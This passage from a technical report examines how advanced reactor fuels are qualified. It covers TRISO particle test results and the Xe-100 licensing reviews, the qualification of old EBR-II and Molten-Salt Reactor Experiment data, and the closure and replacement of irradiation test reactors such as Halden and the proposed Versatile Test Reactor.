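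If nickel caused the failures, they are weak evidence of how fuel would perform in a reactor that has no nickel near its hottest fuel. But they also spoiled the results from the capsule that held more than half of the particles and covered the hotter part of normal operation. The other three normal-operation capsules held 206,640 particles and had up to four failures. That puts an upper bound of about 1 in 23,000 on the failure rate, but for much cooler fuel. AGR-1 and AGR-2 covered the higher temperatures, though with fuel from earlier production runs.

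The campaign also ended early, after the equivalent of 361 days at full power instead of the planned 500. By then 48 of its 54 thermocouples had failed, so engineers had to calculate many of the later temperatures.

### Examination and furnace heating

After AGR-1 and AGR-2, researchers took compacts apart to look for damage that the gas detectors had missed. In most particles, the buffer had separated from the inner carbon layer, but this separation did little harm by itself. The silicon carbide had failed in only about one particle in 52,000.

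According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *X-energy, LLC’s, Xe-100 Licensing Topical Report Mechanistic Source Term Approach, Revision 3* (2025), these failures seem to begin when the shrinking buffer starts a crack that runs through the inner carbon layer. Palladium, a fission product, then appears to travel from the kernel through the crack and corrode the silicon carbide. No fuel performance code models this process, because the material properties are too uncertain. The failure rate therefore comes from counting failures, and there is no validated theory for extending it to other conditions.

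Researchers also heated irradiated compacts in furnaces for hundreds of hours to simulate a loss of reactor cooling. Designers of modern helium-cooled reactors try to keep the fuel below about 1,600°C in such an accident, mainly by limiting the core's power and width so that decay heat can escape through the vessel wall. At 1,600°C, the silicon carbide failed in about one particle in 15,000, with an upper bound of 1 in 5,900. At 1,800°C, the upper bound was about 1 in 770. Particles with intact silicon carbide released very little cesium, but europium and strontium escaped more readily as the temperature and heating time increased.

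Fuel from the last campaign has behaved much the same so far. *Destructive PIE and Safety Testing of Six AGR-5/6/7 Capsule 2 Compacts* (2025) reports that one particle failed completely and two more lost their silicon carbide in a compact heated to 1,800°C. Three in about 2,265 particles is a rate of 1 in 755, close to the earlier upper bound, though one compact is a small sample. At 1,600°C, there was a measurable loss of europium, which the researchers want to study further.

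### Functional containment

A light-water reactor needs a strong containment partly because a broken pipe would release hot, pressurized water that flashes to steam, as the NRC's *Functional Containment Performance Criteria Background* explains. Designers of helium-cooled reactors argue that a similar building would be less useful for their designs. Helium from a broken pipe would escape within minutes or hours, before the fuel reached its highest temperature. After that, little pressure would remain to push out any radioactive material that the hot fuel released later.

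These designers instead use a functional containment, a set of barriers that together limit the release of radioactive material. In the Xe-100, the barriers are the kernel, its coatings, the graphite material around the particles, the particle-free outer shell of each fuel pebble, and the vessels and pipes that hold the helium. X-energy assumes that the reactor building holds back no radioactive material when it calculates how much would escape.

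Whether the NRC would accept such an arrangement had been an open policy question for more than 25 years, according to GAIN, a DOE initiative that supports reactor developers. The NRC staff's September 2018 paper, *Functional Containment Performance Criteria for Non-Light-Water-Reactors* (SECY-18-0096), proposed a method for setting the requirements, and the commissioners approved it on December 4.

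Designers calculate the radiation dose to the public for each category of event and compare it with the limit for that category, rather than meeting a fixed leak rate for a building. For design-basis accidents, the limit is 25 rem (250 millisieverts) for a person at the site boundary during the worst two hours. The same limit applies to light-water reactors, but under this method a designer can meet it with better fuel instead of a stronger building.

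The drawback is that most of the barriers are in the same TRISO particle, so a manufacturing fault could weaken several layers at once. A containment building works even if the fuel was badly made.

### What the NRC accepted in 2020

EPRI submitted the results of AGR-1 and AGR-2 to the NRC in 2019 so that many reactor developers could use them without separate reviews. The NRC approved EPRI's *Uranium Oxycarbide (UCO) Tristructural Isotropic (TRISO) Coated Particle Fuel Performance* (2020) in August 2020. The agency agreed that the tests demonstrated the particles' performance, that new particles with the same measured properties should perform satisfactorily, and that applicants could use the failure rates in their safety analyses.

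The approval concerns properties such as the thickness and density of each layer and lets manufacturers choose their production methods. Large or column-shaped grains in the silicon carbide can make it easier for fission products to escape. EPRI could not establish a numerical limit for grain structure, so its report includes a photograph of roughly the coarsest acceptable structure.

The NRC attached several restrictions:

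- The approval covers the particles only. Each developer must qualify its own compacts or pebbles.
- Developers must justify any carbide content or burnup that differs meaningfully from the tested fuel.
- If their kernels differ in size, they must check that the stresses in the coatings stay within the tested range.
- They must keep the fuel within the tested conditions or justify going beyond them. The most extreme values of temperature, burnup and neutron exposure did not all occur in the same test.
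- They must account for short-lived fission products other than gases, which had decayed before anyone could measure them.

Applicants can use the failure rates directly, with some caution, for fuel below about 1,600°C. For hotter fuel, they must show that the furnace tests match the accident conditions for their own reactor. Rapid increases in power need separate evidence.

### Manufacturing quality, steam and air

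Critics of functional containment point out that it depends heavily on manufacturing quality, and data from the AGR program support them. Pham and colleagues estimated that Capsule 1 contained 16 bare kernels before irradiation began, or about 1 in 19,000 particles. That rate is nearly five times the upper bound on the failure rate during AGR-1, so manufacturing defects could matter more than failures in the reactor.

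Manufacturers can look for such defects by soaking sample compacts in acid, which dissolves exposed uranium. But they would have to test about 300,000 particles without finding a defect to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 are defective. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wants the defect rates in X-energy's safety analysis to be at least as high as those the factory measures.

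The evidence on steam and air is weaker. The Xe-100 makes steam at a higher pressure than its helium, so a broken steam generator tube would push steam towards the core. Water getting into the helium is a realistic concern, since it happened repeatedly at Fort St. Vrain, an earlier US plant. The committee found no data on how steam affects oxycarbide TRISO fuel and called X-energy's assumption that it would not damage the particles "unsubstantiated". X-energy replied that in its simulations the steam never gets through the pebble's outer shell. The committee said the company would have to validate this.

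A few tests of loose particles in air produced high failure rates, but in conditions unlike those in the Xe-100. Other tests were short and mainly measured gases, although metals usually account for most of the dose. US programs planned better tests for decades but lacked suitable furnaces and detectors. The AGR program has now developed the equipment and plans to heat irradiated compacts in both steam and air.

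Supporters cite the margins measured in tests, and their case is strong on heat. The fuel survived hundreds of hours at 1,600°C with few failures, and more than 99% of the particles kept their silicon carbide even at 1,800°C. The committee also expects the Xe-100 to operate with a significant margin. But the margins were measured in helium on fuel from one factory, so they don't establish how steam affects the coatings or whether another factory's fuel will match the quality of the fuel tested.

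### The license reviews of 2025 and 2026

X-energy plans to use its XSTERM code to calculate how much radioactivity an accident would release. In July 2025, the committee supported the plan but doubted that the company could validate the code's fuel model. Most of the failure mechanisms in the model come from uranium dioxide fuel, and designers have eliminated many of them from oxycarbide fuel. The model's figures for the strength of silicon carbide come from German fuel that was considerably stronger than recent US fuel. The NRC staff also noted that X-energy had not based its validation plan on a PIRT.

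The committee suggested that X-energy use the failure rates from AGR-1 and AGR-2 directly and add a margin. This is sensible as long as the reactor stays within the tested conditions, because the measured rates include the effects of palladium corrosion, which the model omits. The approach would not help with steam, for which there are no failures to count. The staff postponed their detailed review of XSTERM to a later application.

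The NRC finished its safety evaluation of the preliminary design and research program for the first Xe-100 plant, Long Mott in Texas, on October 30, 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Texas SMR plant moves to final permitting stage*, 2026). It issued the construction permit, its first for a pebble-bed reactor, on November 9 (Patel, *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow’s Xe-100 HTGR*, 2026). *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (World Nuclear News, 2026) says that the fuel's expected performance should allow an emergency planning zone of 400 meters, compared with 10 miles for conventional plants. An error about the fuel would therefore affect people not covered by detailed emergency plans.

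The permit defers the fuel's final qualification to the operating license stage. The NRC's advisory committee likewise listed the sodium-cooled Natrium reactor's functional containment among the subjects that need special attention at that stage.

X-energy's fuel will come from a new factory run by its subsidiary TRISO-X. Samples of TRISO-X fuel are being irradiated in the Advanced Test Reactor, according to the Department of Energy's *TRISO-X Receives NRC Special Nuclear Material License for Advanced Fuel Fabrication Facility*. In mid-2026, X-energy was still revising its method for qualifying the pebbles. Dow, the chemical company developing Long Mott, has not decided whether to build the plant. It does not expect to start the plant before the early 2030s, which leaves several years for the missing tests.

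## Using old experimental data for sodium-cooled and molten-salt reactors

The DOE could gather new data on TRISO fuel because it had a working reactor in which to irradiate the fuel. Developers of sodium-cooled and molten-salt reactors depend much more on experiments from the 1950s to the 1990s, because the United States has closed the reactors that produced the data. The sodium data are extensive, and the NRC has accepted a process for checking the fuel records. The molten-salt data come mostly from one small reactor that ran for less than five years.

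### Why a regulator cannot simply accept old data

Old measurements can still be accurate, but a regulator needs to know how large their errors might be. Estimating those errors depends on records of how technicians calibrated the instruments, who took the readings and what happened to the samples. Laboratories often lost such records or never kept them. The NRC's quality assurance rules date from 1970, so experiments from the 1950s and 1960s could not have followed them.

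Old test data can have gaps even when the project was well documented, as with the Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a sodium-cooled reactor that Argonne National Laboratory ran in Idaho from 1964 to 1994. *Benchmark Specifications and Data Requirements for EBR-II Shutdown Heat Removal Tests* (Sumner and Wei, 2012) collects what modern analysts need to simulate two of the reactor's safety tests. Several instruments had failed before the tests. For one test, there is no heat balance for the main sodium circuit, so the starting power comes from a report written after the run. The detectors measured only the power from fission, so analysts have to estimate the decay heat.

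Even accurate, well-documented results from an old experiment may not apply if a developer chooses a different alloy, salt or fuel.

### Four ways to qualify existing data

NQA-1, the quality standard that the US nuclear industry uses, has an appendix on qualifying existing data. It recognizes four methods:

| Method | What it requires | Main difficulty with old data |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent quality program | Evidence that the original work met the substance of today's rules | Needs calibration and training records |
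| Corroboration | Agreement with other data | Needs a comparable experiment |
| Confirmatory tests | New measurements of the same quantity | Needs surviving samples or a suitable facility |
| Peer review | Experts' judgment of the methods, uncertainties and interpretation | Depends on the experts and their independence |

A federal rule on nuclear waste disposal, reproduced by CustomsMobile, includes the same four methods for data that predate a project's quality program. These methods address whether a measurement is sound. The applicant must show separately that the measurement applies to the new reactor.

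### Argonne's metallic-fuel records

EBR-II used metal fuel in thin steel tubes called pins, whereas most power reactors use ceramic uranium oxide. Argonne keeps a database of about 1,900 of these pins, most of which contain a uranium-zirconium alloy. *Qualification of Metallic Fuel Data for Advanced SFR Applications* (2022) describes how the laboratory tried to qualify the data, beginning with the density of the fuel in a single pin, T314.

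Reviewers looked for an equivalent quality program at the laboratory that had examined the pin. They found the laboratory's quality plan, the measurement procedures, the original data books and diagrams of how technicians had cut the pin, but not the calibration and training records. These documents were reasonable evidence that the laboratory had intended to meet the standard, but not enough to demonstrate that it had. Density is one of the simplest measurements made on used fuel. If the density data failed this review, data from more complicated measurements were unlikely to pass, so Argonne gave up on this method for the whole collection.

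Corroboration was not possible either, because no other program, in the United States or abroad, had produced a comparable data set. Argonne National Laboratory's *Quality Assurance Program Plan for SFR Metallic Fuel Data Qualification* (2020) shows that the laboratory deleted confirmatory testing from the list in October 2019, less than a month after the NRC sent questions about the plan. The NRC's evaluation describes the deletion as Argonne's choice, while the 2022 paper attributes it to the NRC's review.

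The remaining option was peer review, in which fuel experts examine each type of measurement, judge whether its uncertainties are acceptable and write a report that must include any dissent. They also have to work out how to read the data. For example, technicians measured the diameter of a fuel pin by running rollers along it, but the surviving traces lack scales, scan directions and uncertainties. To find where the fuel begins, an analyst looks for the point in the trace where the rollers hit a narrower part of the end plug, then adds a distance taken from a drawing or a neutron image of the pin.

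The NRC approved the plan in April 2020, audited Argonne's use of it in 2021, and found the controls sufficient. The approval covered only the process, so a company that uses the data must still justify its own fuel.

Peer review is a sensible choice here, but it is not fully independent, because the plan allows the review team to include experts who helped produce and analyze the data in the 1980s and 1990s. These experts best understand what the traces mean but are the least likely to suspect a mistake in their own methods. The temperatures and burnups in the database were calculated with old computer codes, so Argonne also has to check those codes under a separate plan.

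Qualifying old data is slow, and Argonne sets priorities by what developers need. Argonne began with data for Oklo's small Aurora reactor, whose fuel was designed to reach a burnup of only about 1%. By 2022 it was also qualifying data for TerraPower's Natrium reactor.

### The EBR-II tests of April 3, 1986

EBR-II produced 62.5 megawatts of heat, and its core, main pumps and heat exchanger sat in a pool of about 340 cubic meters of sodium. On April 3, 1986, its operators ran two tests from full power to find out whether the reactor would shut itself down without control rods. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) describes both tests.

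The operators first simulated a complete loss of outside power. They bypassed the automatic systems that would have inserted the rods, then switched off the two main pumps and the pump in the second sodium loop, which carries heat to the steam plant. The main pumps took about 95 seconds to coast to a stop. After that, natural circulation cooled the core, with help from a small pump on battery power.

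As the flow fell, the sodium in the core became hotter, and the sodium and steel expanded. The fuel assemblies moved slightly apart and more neutrons escaped, so fewer were left to cause fission. The power dropped until only decay heat remained.

Metal fuel was important to this result. When fuel cools, its uranium-238 captures fewer neutrons, which pushes the power back up. Oxide fuel conducts heat poorly and runs much hotter than the coolant, so its temperature drops a lot as the power falls, and the coolant then has to stay hot to hold the power down. Metal fuel runs only a little hotter than the sodium around it, so it cools less and pushes the power up much less.

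Planchon and colleagues predicted that the cladding of the hottest pin could reach 802°C, including an allowance for uncertainty. This figure was calculated, but temperatures measured in an instrumented assembly agreed well with the prediction for that assembly. The normal limit for an expected upset was 715°C. To justify exceeding it, the team had heated fuel in furnaces and run a special assembly in the reactor until a pin failed. In an earlier full-power test, the pumps took 300 seconds to stop, and the predicted peak was only 672°C.

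Time at temperature matters because hot metal fuel can react with its cladding and form a liquid that eats into the steel. *Operating and Test Experience with EBR-II, the IFR Prototype* (Sackett, 1997) reports that a different fuel alloy, containing plutonium, consumed 26% of its cladding's thickness in an hour at 800°C. The hottest part of the 1986 test lasted much less than an hour.

Later that day, the operators brought the reactor back to full power and stopped the flow in the second sodium loop, so that heat could no longer reach the steam plant. The sodium entering the core gradually warmed, the steel plate that supports the fuel expanded, and the power fell again. Engineers could estimate the necessary warming in advance. They measure reactivity, the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or shrink, in units called dollars. Going from zero to full power cost EBR-II 0.30 dollars, which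 the core would give back as the power fell to zero. Each degree of warming at the inlet removed about 0.0072 dollars, so shutting the reactor down required

0.30 ÷ 0.0072 ≈ 42°C

The measured rise was about the same. The temperature at the top of the core never exceeded its starting value and fell as the power dropped.

The EBR-II tests are strong evidence about a loss of cooling, but they did not show that the reactor could survive every accident without inserting its control rods. The engineers had modified the pump controls so that the pumps would coast for longer, and their analysis showed that a much faster stop from high power would have required the rods. They also cut power to the motors that move the rods, because withdrawing a rod by mistake could easily have overwhelmed the natural shutdown effects. Throughout the loss-of-flow test, a special high-temperature trip was available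 to insert the rods.

### How well modern codes reproduce the tests

The IAEA organized a comparison of codes with EBR-II data from 2012 to 2016. *EBR-II Passive Safety Demonstration Tests Benchmark Analyses* (Briggs, Del Nevo and colleagues, 2017) reports that 19 organizations from 11 countries took part. They simulated the 1986 loss-of-flow test and a 1984 test in which the control rods did go in. Their calculations were blind until they received the measurements in February 2014.

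*Conclusions of a Benchmark Study on the EBR-II SHRT-45R Experiment* (Zhang, Bates and colleagues, 2017) reports that a model's results for the 1986 test depended strongly on how well it represented the slowing pumps, the resistance to flow, and the expansion of the coolant and core. Simple models of the core's outward expansion worked well enough, partly because EBR-II's core was mechanically simple. Temperatures at the core outlet were harder to match because they depended on each sensor's exact position. Faulty flow meters in two instrumented assemblies prevented a closer check of how the flow redistributed as the pumps slowed, and improving the codes cannot recover that information.

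In *Analysis of the EBR-II SHRT-45R Unprotected Loss of Flow Experiment*, Van Rooijen and Mochizuki (2015) predicted the main properties of the chain reaction to within about 1%, but consistently overestimated the outlet temperature and could not easily explain why. Argonne National Laboratory's *SAS4A/SASSYS-1 Validation with EBR-II Tests Performed During the SHRT Testing Program* reports good agreement with measured power, flow and temperature in every simulated test, including those with a loss of heat removal. Argonne's analysts already knew the measurements and had refined models from the IAEA project, so this was not a blind prediction.

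### How far the EBR-II data reach Natrium

Natrium is also a pool-type sodium reactor with uranium-zirconium fuel, but it is designed to produce 840 megawatts of heat, more than 13 times as much as EBR-II. A larger core loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so the same expansion may have a different effect on reactivity. Its assemblies can also bend and press against one another in more complicated ways, so the simple expansion models that worked for EBR-II may not be accurate enough.

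Planchon and colleagues argued that metal-fueled reactors of all sizes would respond favorably, but their evidence for large reactors came from calculations. They also proposed using small disturbances to check how a reactor responds. Before the 1986 tests, they had slightly changed EBR-II's flow and inlet temperature and measured the change in power, and these measurements reliably predicted the full-power results. Natrium's operators could make similar measurements during startup without risking the core.

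Tests at the Fast Flux Test Facility, a larger, 400-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor in Washington State, provide some useful data. Thomas, Sumner and Moisseytsev checked Argonne's code against them in *SAS4A/SASSYS-1 Validation with FFTF Tests*. However, the reactor ran mainly on oxide fuel, and its loss-of-flow tests without rod insertion began at half power or less and used gas-filled devices to help reduce the power.

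The fuel records apply to new reactors better than the whole-plant tests do, because a pin's behavior depends on its own temperature, burnup and radiation exposure, not on the size of the plant. Argonne's database covers burnups up to 20%, peak fuel temperatures from about 560°C to 800°C, and three types of cladding, including 559 pins clad in HT9, the steel TerraPower plans to use. But most pins experienced milder conditions than these extremes, and the highest temperature and burnup did not occur at the same place in a pin. EBR-II's fuel columns were only about 34 centimeters tall, which makes the longer pins from the Fast Flux Test Facility especially valuable, though there are fewer of them.

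*Development of a fuel safety research program for metallic fast reactor fuels* reports that more than 130,000 metal pins were irradiated in the two reactors. It cites expert reviews that found the existing knowledge sufficient to license a sodium-cooled reactor, provided that the fuel stays within conservative limits drawn from the data. *Metal Fuel Qualification* (Williams, Matthews and colleagues, 2023), an assessment sponsored by the NRC, is more cautious. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC report looks at uranium-zirconium fuel system*, the assessment treats the reaction between fuel and cladding as acceptable within stated limits, but presents its work as the beginning of the qualification process. The existing data give good support to a first Natrium core that stays within those limits, but a later fuel with a higher burnup would need new irradiations.

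### The Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment

Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran the Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment from June 1965 to December 1969. Uranium dissolved in a fluoride salt flowed through a graphite core at about 650°C. The reactor sustained a chain reaction for about 17,700 hours and produced as much heat as it would have in 13,200 hours, or about a year and a half, at full power.

The full power of the Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment is slightly uncertain. Heat measurements put it at about 8 megawatts, but changes in the uranium's isotopes indicated about 7.4. A developer who uses the data to check a code has to allow for this difference, since it affects every quantity that depends on the amount of fission.

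The Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment showed that a salt-fueled reactor could run steadily. The salt remained chemically stable under radiation while it was hot, the graphite remained in good condition, and general corrosion of the nickel alloy that contained the salt was slight. Helium bubbles removed xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons. In 1968 the operators extracted the original uranium on site and replaced it with uranium-233, which no reactor had used as its main fuel before.

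Researchers discovered some of the most important problems only after the shutdown, when they examined the reactor or its leftover fuel. They found shallow cracks along the grain boundaries of metal that had touched the fuel salt, and traced the cracks to tellurium, a fission product. Oak Ridge later developed modified alloys and found that controlling the salt's chemistry reduced the cracking, but the government ended the program before anyone could test these remedies in a power reactor.

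Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, was another problem. Neutrons produce it from the lithium in the salt, and it passes through hot metal, so in a power plant it could get through the heat exchangers into the steam system. The experiment released its heat to the air and had no steam system, so it could not test how well a plant would contain tritium.

The last surprise came in 1994, when workers found uranium in the gas pipes and about 2.6 kilograms of it in a charcoal filter. That much uranium-233 in one place raised concerns about an accidental chain reaction. Oak Ridge had left the fuel salt to solidify in tanks, where radiation slowly freed fluorine from the cold salt, and the fluorine turned some of the uranium into a gas. No operating test could have revealed this problem, because it arises in cold, stored salt.

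### How far the salt data reach a commercial reactor

An equivalent quality program is the hardest of the four data-qualification methods to claim for the Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment, because the experiment ended before the NRC's quality rules existed. Corroborating data are also limited, since the only earlier US salt-fueled reactor, the Aircraft Reactor Experiment of 1954, ran for about nine days. Confirmatory tests are more promising than they were for Argonne's fuel pins, because a laboratory can make fresh salt and measure its properties again. Peer review would still have to cover most of the data that only a running reactor could produce.

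How much of the evidence applies to a new reactor depends on its design. A graphite-moderated reactor with a fluoride salt similar to that used in the Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment can use much of the experiment's data on chemistry and reactor physics. But a commercial unit might produce several hundred megawatts of heat, about 50 times as much as the experiment, and run for many years. The experiment's year and a half of full-power exposure is therefore weak evidence of how long the commercial unit's metal and graphite will last. Most developers also plan to use uranium enriched to less than 20%, compared with about 33% in the experiment's first fuel, which changes the amount of uranium in the salt and how much plutonium builds up.

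A fast reactor fueled with chloride salt can draw on the experiment's lessons about pumps, maintenance and storage hazards that don't involve tritium, but the experiment provides almost no direct data on its fuel. A reactor that uses fluoride salt only to cool solid TRISO fuel can use the corrosion data, though tellurium should matter less because the fuel particles retain most fission products.

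Salt fuel also needs a different kind of qualification because it has no cladding that can fail or pins that inspectors can measure, and its composition changes as the reactor runs. In 2021 the NRC published a draft method for qualifying such fuel, developed with Oak Ridge. Small salt reactors can now provide some of the missing measurements, but evidence on long-term corrosion will take decades to collect unless researchers find a reliable way to accelerate the tests.

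## The loss and replacement of irradiation test facilities

A developer who chooses a new alloy or wants to leave fuel in the core for longer needs new data from a test reactor, which is a research reactor with room for samples in or around its core. Several of the most useful test reactors closed permanently in the 2010s, and the United States has had no fast-neutron test reactor since EBR-II shut down in 1994. The first advanced plants are getting construction permits anyway, because their designers stay close to conditions that older tests covered. The shortage of test reactors matters more for the fuels and materials that designers want to introduce later.

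### What a test reactor provides

A laboratory can heat steel in a furnace or corrode it in hot salt, but it cannot easily reproduce years of neutron damage. Fast neutrons knock atoms out of place in a metal, which can make it swell or become brittle. Engineers measure this damage in displacements per atom (dpa), the average number of times each atom has been knocked out of place. Fuel burnup also requires a reactor.

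Engineers can also use a test reactor to stress fuel deliberately. In a power ramp, they quickly raise the power of a fuel rod, so the pellets expand and press on the cladding, which may crack. They can simulate an accident by cutting off a rod's cooling or giving it a burst of power, while instruments record what happens inside.

Most test reactors supply mainly thermal neutrons, which have energies below about 1 electronvolt. Fast neutrons have at least about 100,000 times as much energy. A thermal test reactor is suitable for testing fuel for water-cooled and helium-cooled plants, but it poorly reproduces the conditions in a sodium-cooled one. Fuel absorbs many thermal neutrons near its surface, so the outside of a sample produces too much of the heat. The cladding also receives too few fast neutrons to be damaged at a realistic rate.

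Even a powerful test reactor needs years to irradiate a material to a high dose. France's Jules Horowitz Reactor, which is still under construction, should deliver up to 16 displacements per atom (dpa) a year, according to *JHR's applicability to fusion research* (2025). A sample would need more than six years there to reach 100 dpa, even if the reactor never stopped.

A stronger neutron source would shorten the wait but make the test less realistic. Some displaced atoms return to their places given time, and corrosion and the slow stretching of hot metal depend on time as well as neutron exposure. The TRISO program limited its acceleration to about three times the normal rate for a similar reason. Ion beams can imitate neutron damage much faster, but only in a thin surface layer. Bhowmik, Xing and colleagues (2026) report that qualifying a new fuel or structural material has taken about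 20 years.

### What the Halden reactor measured

The Halden reactor in Norway ran from 1958 to 2018 and was one of the main sources of data on light-water reactor fuel. *Post-Halden Reactor Irradiation Testing for ATF* (Jensen, Wachs and colleagues, 2018) reports that Halden's coolant ran at 240°C, whereas most research reactors stay below 100°C, which made it easier to test samples at power-plant temperatures. The paper also reports that the reactor typically had about ten test loops in operation, each with its own water pressure, temperature and chemistry.

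Halden's neutron flux was fairly low, so materials aged slowly there. Its strength was measuring fuel while the reactor ran. Technicians could take a used rod from a commercial plant, cut it to length, fit sensors and put it into a Halden loop. The sensors therefore did not have to survive the years in which the rod built up its burnup. Technicians could also remove rods between runs to inspect them and repair the instruments.

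For power ramps, engineers surrounded a rod with a coil filled with helium-3, a gas that absorbs neutrons. When they lowered the gas pressure, more neutrons reached the rod and its power rose, with little effect on the rest of the core.

By 2018, Halden had the last facility in the Western world for simulating loss-of-coolant accidents on fuel inside a reactor. Its tests drew attention to how high-burnup fuel pellets can break into small pieces, slump inside the swollen cladding and spill out if the cladding bursts. The Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) reports that code developers used Halden's results to validate their models of fuel and of these accidents.

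### Why Halden closed and who lost access

More than 130 organizations in 20 countries took part in the Halden project. The United States was the largest user, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Accident Tolerant Fuel Tests Move Ahead While Halden Calls a Halt*. The DOE, the NRC and EPRI all bought tests there, and every US developer of accident-tolerant fuel had either bought tests or planned to. This fuel is meant to survive longer than ordinary fuel if a water-cooled reactor overheats.

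This demand did not cover the costs. About 40% of the project's funding came from separate contracts with individual customers, but these contracts had dwindled. The operator, Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE), had lost more than €18 million on its nuclear operations over seven years, according to World Nuclear News' *Halden Reactor to be decommissioned*. The reactor was already out of service with a faulty valve when IFE's board decided not to restart it. IFE announced the closure on June 27, 2018 (Holcombe, Haugen and colleagues, 2018).

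The losses averaged about €2.6 million a year, small compared with the cost of a new test reactor. But a single Norwegian institute carried the financial risk of a facility that regulators and companies in many countries relied on.

### What FIDES can and cannot replace

The Nuclear Energy Agency responded with FIDES, a framework under which members pay jointly for experiments at several existing reactors. The agency's *Second Framework for Irradiation Experiments (FIDES‑II)* puts members' fees for 2024 to 2027 at €13 million and the value of the work at about €30 million. The members are 14 countries and the European Commission.

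FIDES had nine programs under way in April 2026, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency (2026). They cover power ramps, simulated accidents, the slow deformation of cladding, and materials for advanced reactors. The programs address many of the questions once studied at Halden and keep specialists in practice.

FIDES has been slower to restore the tests themselves. Jensen and colleagues wanted two new water loops in Idaho's Advanced Test Reactor by 2022 and a loss-of-coolant loop at TREAT, a nearby reactor for accident tests, by 2021. They also needed Idaho to lift a moratorium on receiving research quantities of used commercial fuel. FIDES did not complete its first test of high-burnup fuel under a sudden power surge until 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Joint NEA project performs high-burnup test* (2025). By then, Idaho National Laboratory could rebuild used commercial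 rods for testing. In April 2026, members reviewed results from a second high-burnup test at TREAT and a trial of instruments for power ramps.

FIDES also depends on reactors that other organizations own and could close. Jensen and colleagues expected Halden's volume of testing to be hard to replace even with several reactors sharing the work. A regulator can still get an answer to an urgent question, but the wait is longer and fewer tests can be repeated.

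### The Versatile Test Reactor

Halden's closure left a gap in thermal-neutron testing. The DOE proposed to build the Versatile Test Reactor (VTR) in Idaho for fast-neutron testing. The sodium-cooled reactor would have produced 300 megawatts of heat, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, and no electricity. Companies and universities would have used its neutrons to test fuels, metals and sensors, free of charge if they published the results.

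The DOE estimated that the Versatile Test Reactor (VTR) would cost $2.6 billion to $5.8 billion, according to Physics Today's *Idaho project tests the limits of DOE aid to advanced reactors* (2021). Jeff Terry, a physicist at the Illinois Institute of Technology, said that the VTR could finish in three years a materials study that would take ten in the Advanced Test Reactor. Roglans-Ribas, the project's acting manager, argued in *Setting the record straight on the Versatile Test Reactor* that it would give every US vendor, laboratory and university access to fast neutrons.

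Critics asked why taxpayers should pay for two similar reactors. The DOE had already committed up to $2 billion to Natrium, which was due to start years before the VTR. Edwin Lyman proposed adapting Natrium to serve as both a power plant and a test reactor. Kemal Pasamehmetoglu, who led the VTR project at Idaho National Laboratory, replied that the two missions were incompatible and that a combined reactor would do neither well. His objection is serious because a power plant's owner wants to run without interruption, while experimenters want to change samples and conditions. But GE Hitachi had proposed a combined reactor in 2016, so the industry considered the idea at least plausible.

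Others doubted that the DOE could afford both the VTR and its demonstration plants. Richard Meserve, a former NRC chairman, called affordability the fundamental question. Seth Grae, whose company Lightbridge develops fuel for existing reactors, said that about $30 million would triple the Advanced Test Reactor's capacity. That would have expanded thermal-neutron testing at low cost, but it would not have supplied the fast neutrons that the VTR was meant to provide.

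Congress supported the idea of a fast test reactor in 2018, but senators later complained that the DOE had no commitments of money from companies or foreign governments. They told the department to produce a plan for a public-private partnership. According to SRS Watch, an advocacy group that opposed the project, the DOE eventually confirmed that no such plan existed (*DOE Belatedly Admits it Stiffed Congress on Plan for Versatile Test Reactor*, 2023).

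The DOE requested $145 million for the Versatile Test Reactor for fiscal year 2022, and Congress gave it nothing. *Fissile material programs in the US budgets for 2022 and 2023* (von Hippel, 2022) attributes the refusal to weak private interest and the project's overlap with Natrium. The DOE requested another $45 million and formally chose the Idaho site in August 2022. But by April 2023 the United States had no plan to build an advanced test reactor, according to *The imperative of the Versatile Test Reactor for nuclear innovation* (Toth and Ryan, 2023).

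### Where fast neutrons are available now

Russia's BOR-60, which has run since 1969, has been the main facility for accelerated fast-neutron tests, and TerraPower used it for some of its work. US researchers had sometimes struggled to get access, according to the National Academies' *Merits and Viability of Different Nuclear Fuel Cycles and Technology Options* (2023). Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made any dependence on its nuclear industry much riskier, and TerraPower had to find a new source of fuel, Power Magazine reported. Sanctions could cut off access to BOR-60 halfway through a ten-year irradiation, so a developer would be unwise to plan one there.

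China and India also have small experimental fast reactors, but a US company could not easily use either as a substitute. Japan may be a better prospect. The European developer newcleo has agreed to test materials in Japan's Joyo reactor (*newcleo JAEA to test materials for LFRs*, Nuclear Engineering International). In the United States, Oklo is developing a private fast test reactor called Pluto (Nuclear Engineering International), but it may not let competitors use it.

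Researchers can partly imitate a fast reactor in the Advanced Test Reactor by wrapping samples in cadmium, which absorbs thermal neutrons. This spreads heat more evenly through the fuel, and Idaho researchers reported in 2017 that the results were realistic enough for developing fast-reactor fuel. But cadmium adds no fast neutrons, so it does not speed up damage to the cladding.

### Test facilities in the United States

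The main US facilities do different jobs, and none combines fast neutrons with room for long tests.

| Facility | Main use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced Test Reactor, Idaho | Long irradiations of fuel and materials | Too few fast neutrons, and the Navy uses much of the space |
| TREAT, Idaho | Short bursts of power that simulate accidents | Cannot build up burnup |
| High Flux Isotope Reactor, Tennessee | Intense irradiation of small samples | Little room for full-size fuel |
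| DOME, Idaho | Running a complete reactor of up to 20 megawatts of heat | Tests one developer's reactor at a time |

The Advanced Test Reactor dates from 1967 and remains the center of US fuel testing. In November 2025, X-energy's fuel pebbles began a 13-month irradiation there, according to the Department of Energy's *X-energy Begins First Irradiation Tests of Advanced Nuclear Fuel Pebbles* (2025).

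TREAT restarted in late 2017 after a long shutdown. Its operators recently ran the world's first safety test of high-burnup fast reactor fuel in more than 20 years, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. and Japan Perform First Fast Reactor Fuel Safety Test* (2025). They used metal fuel saved from EBR-II, but the supply is finite and includes only the alloys that EBR-II irradiated.

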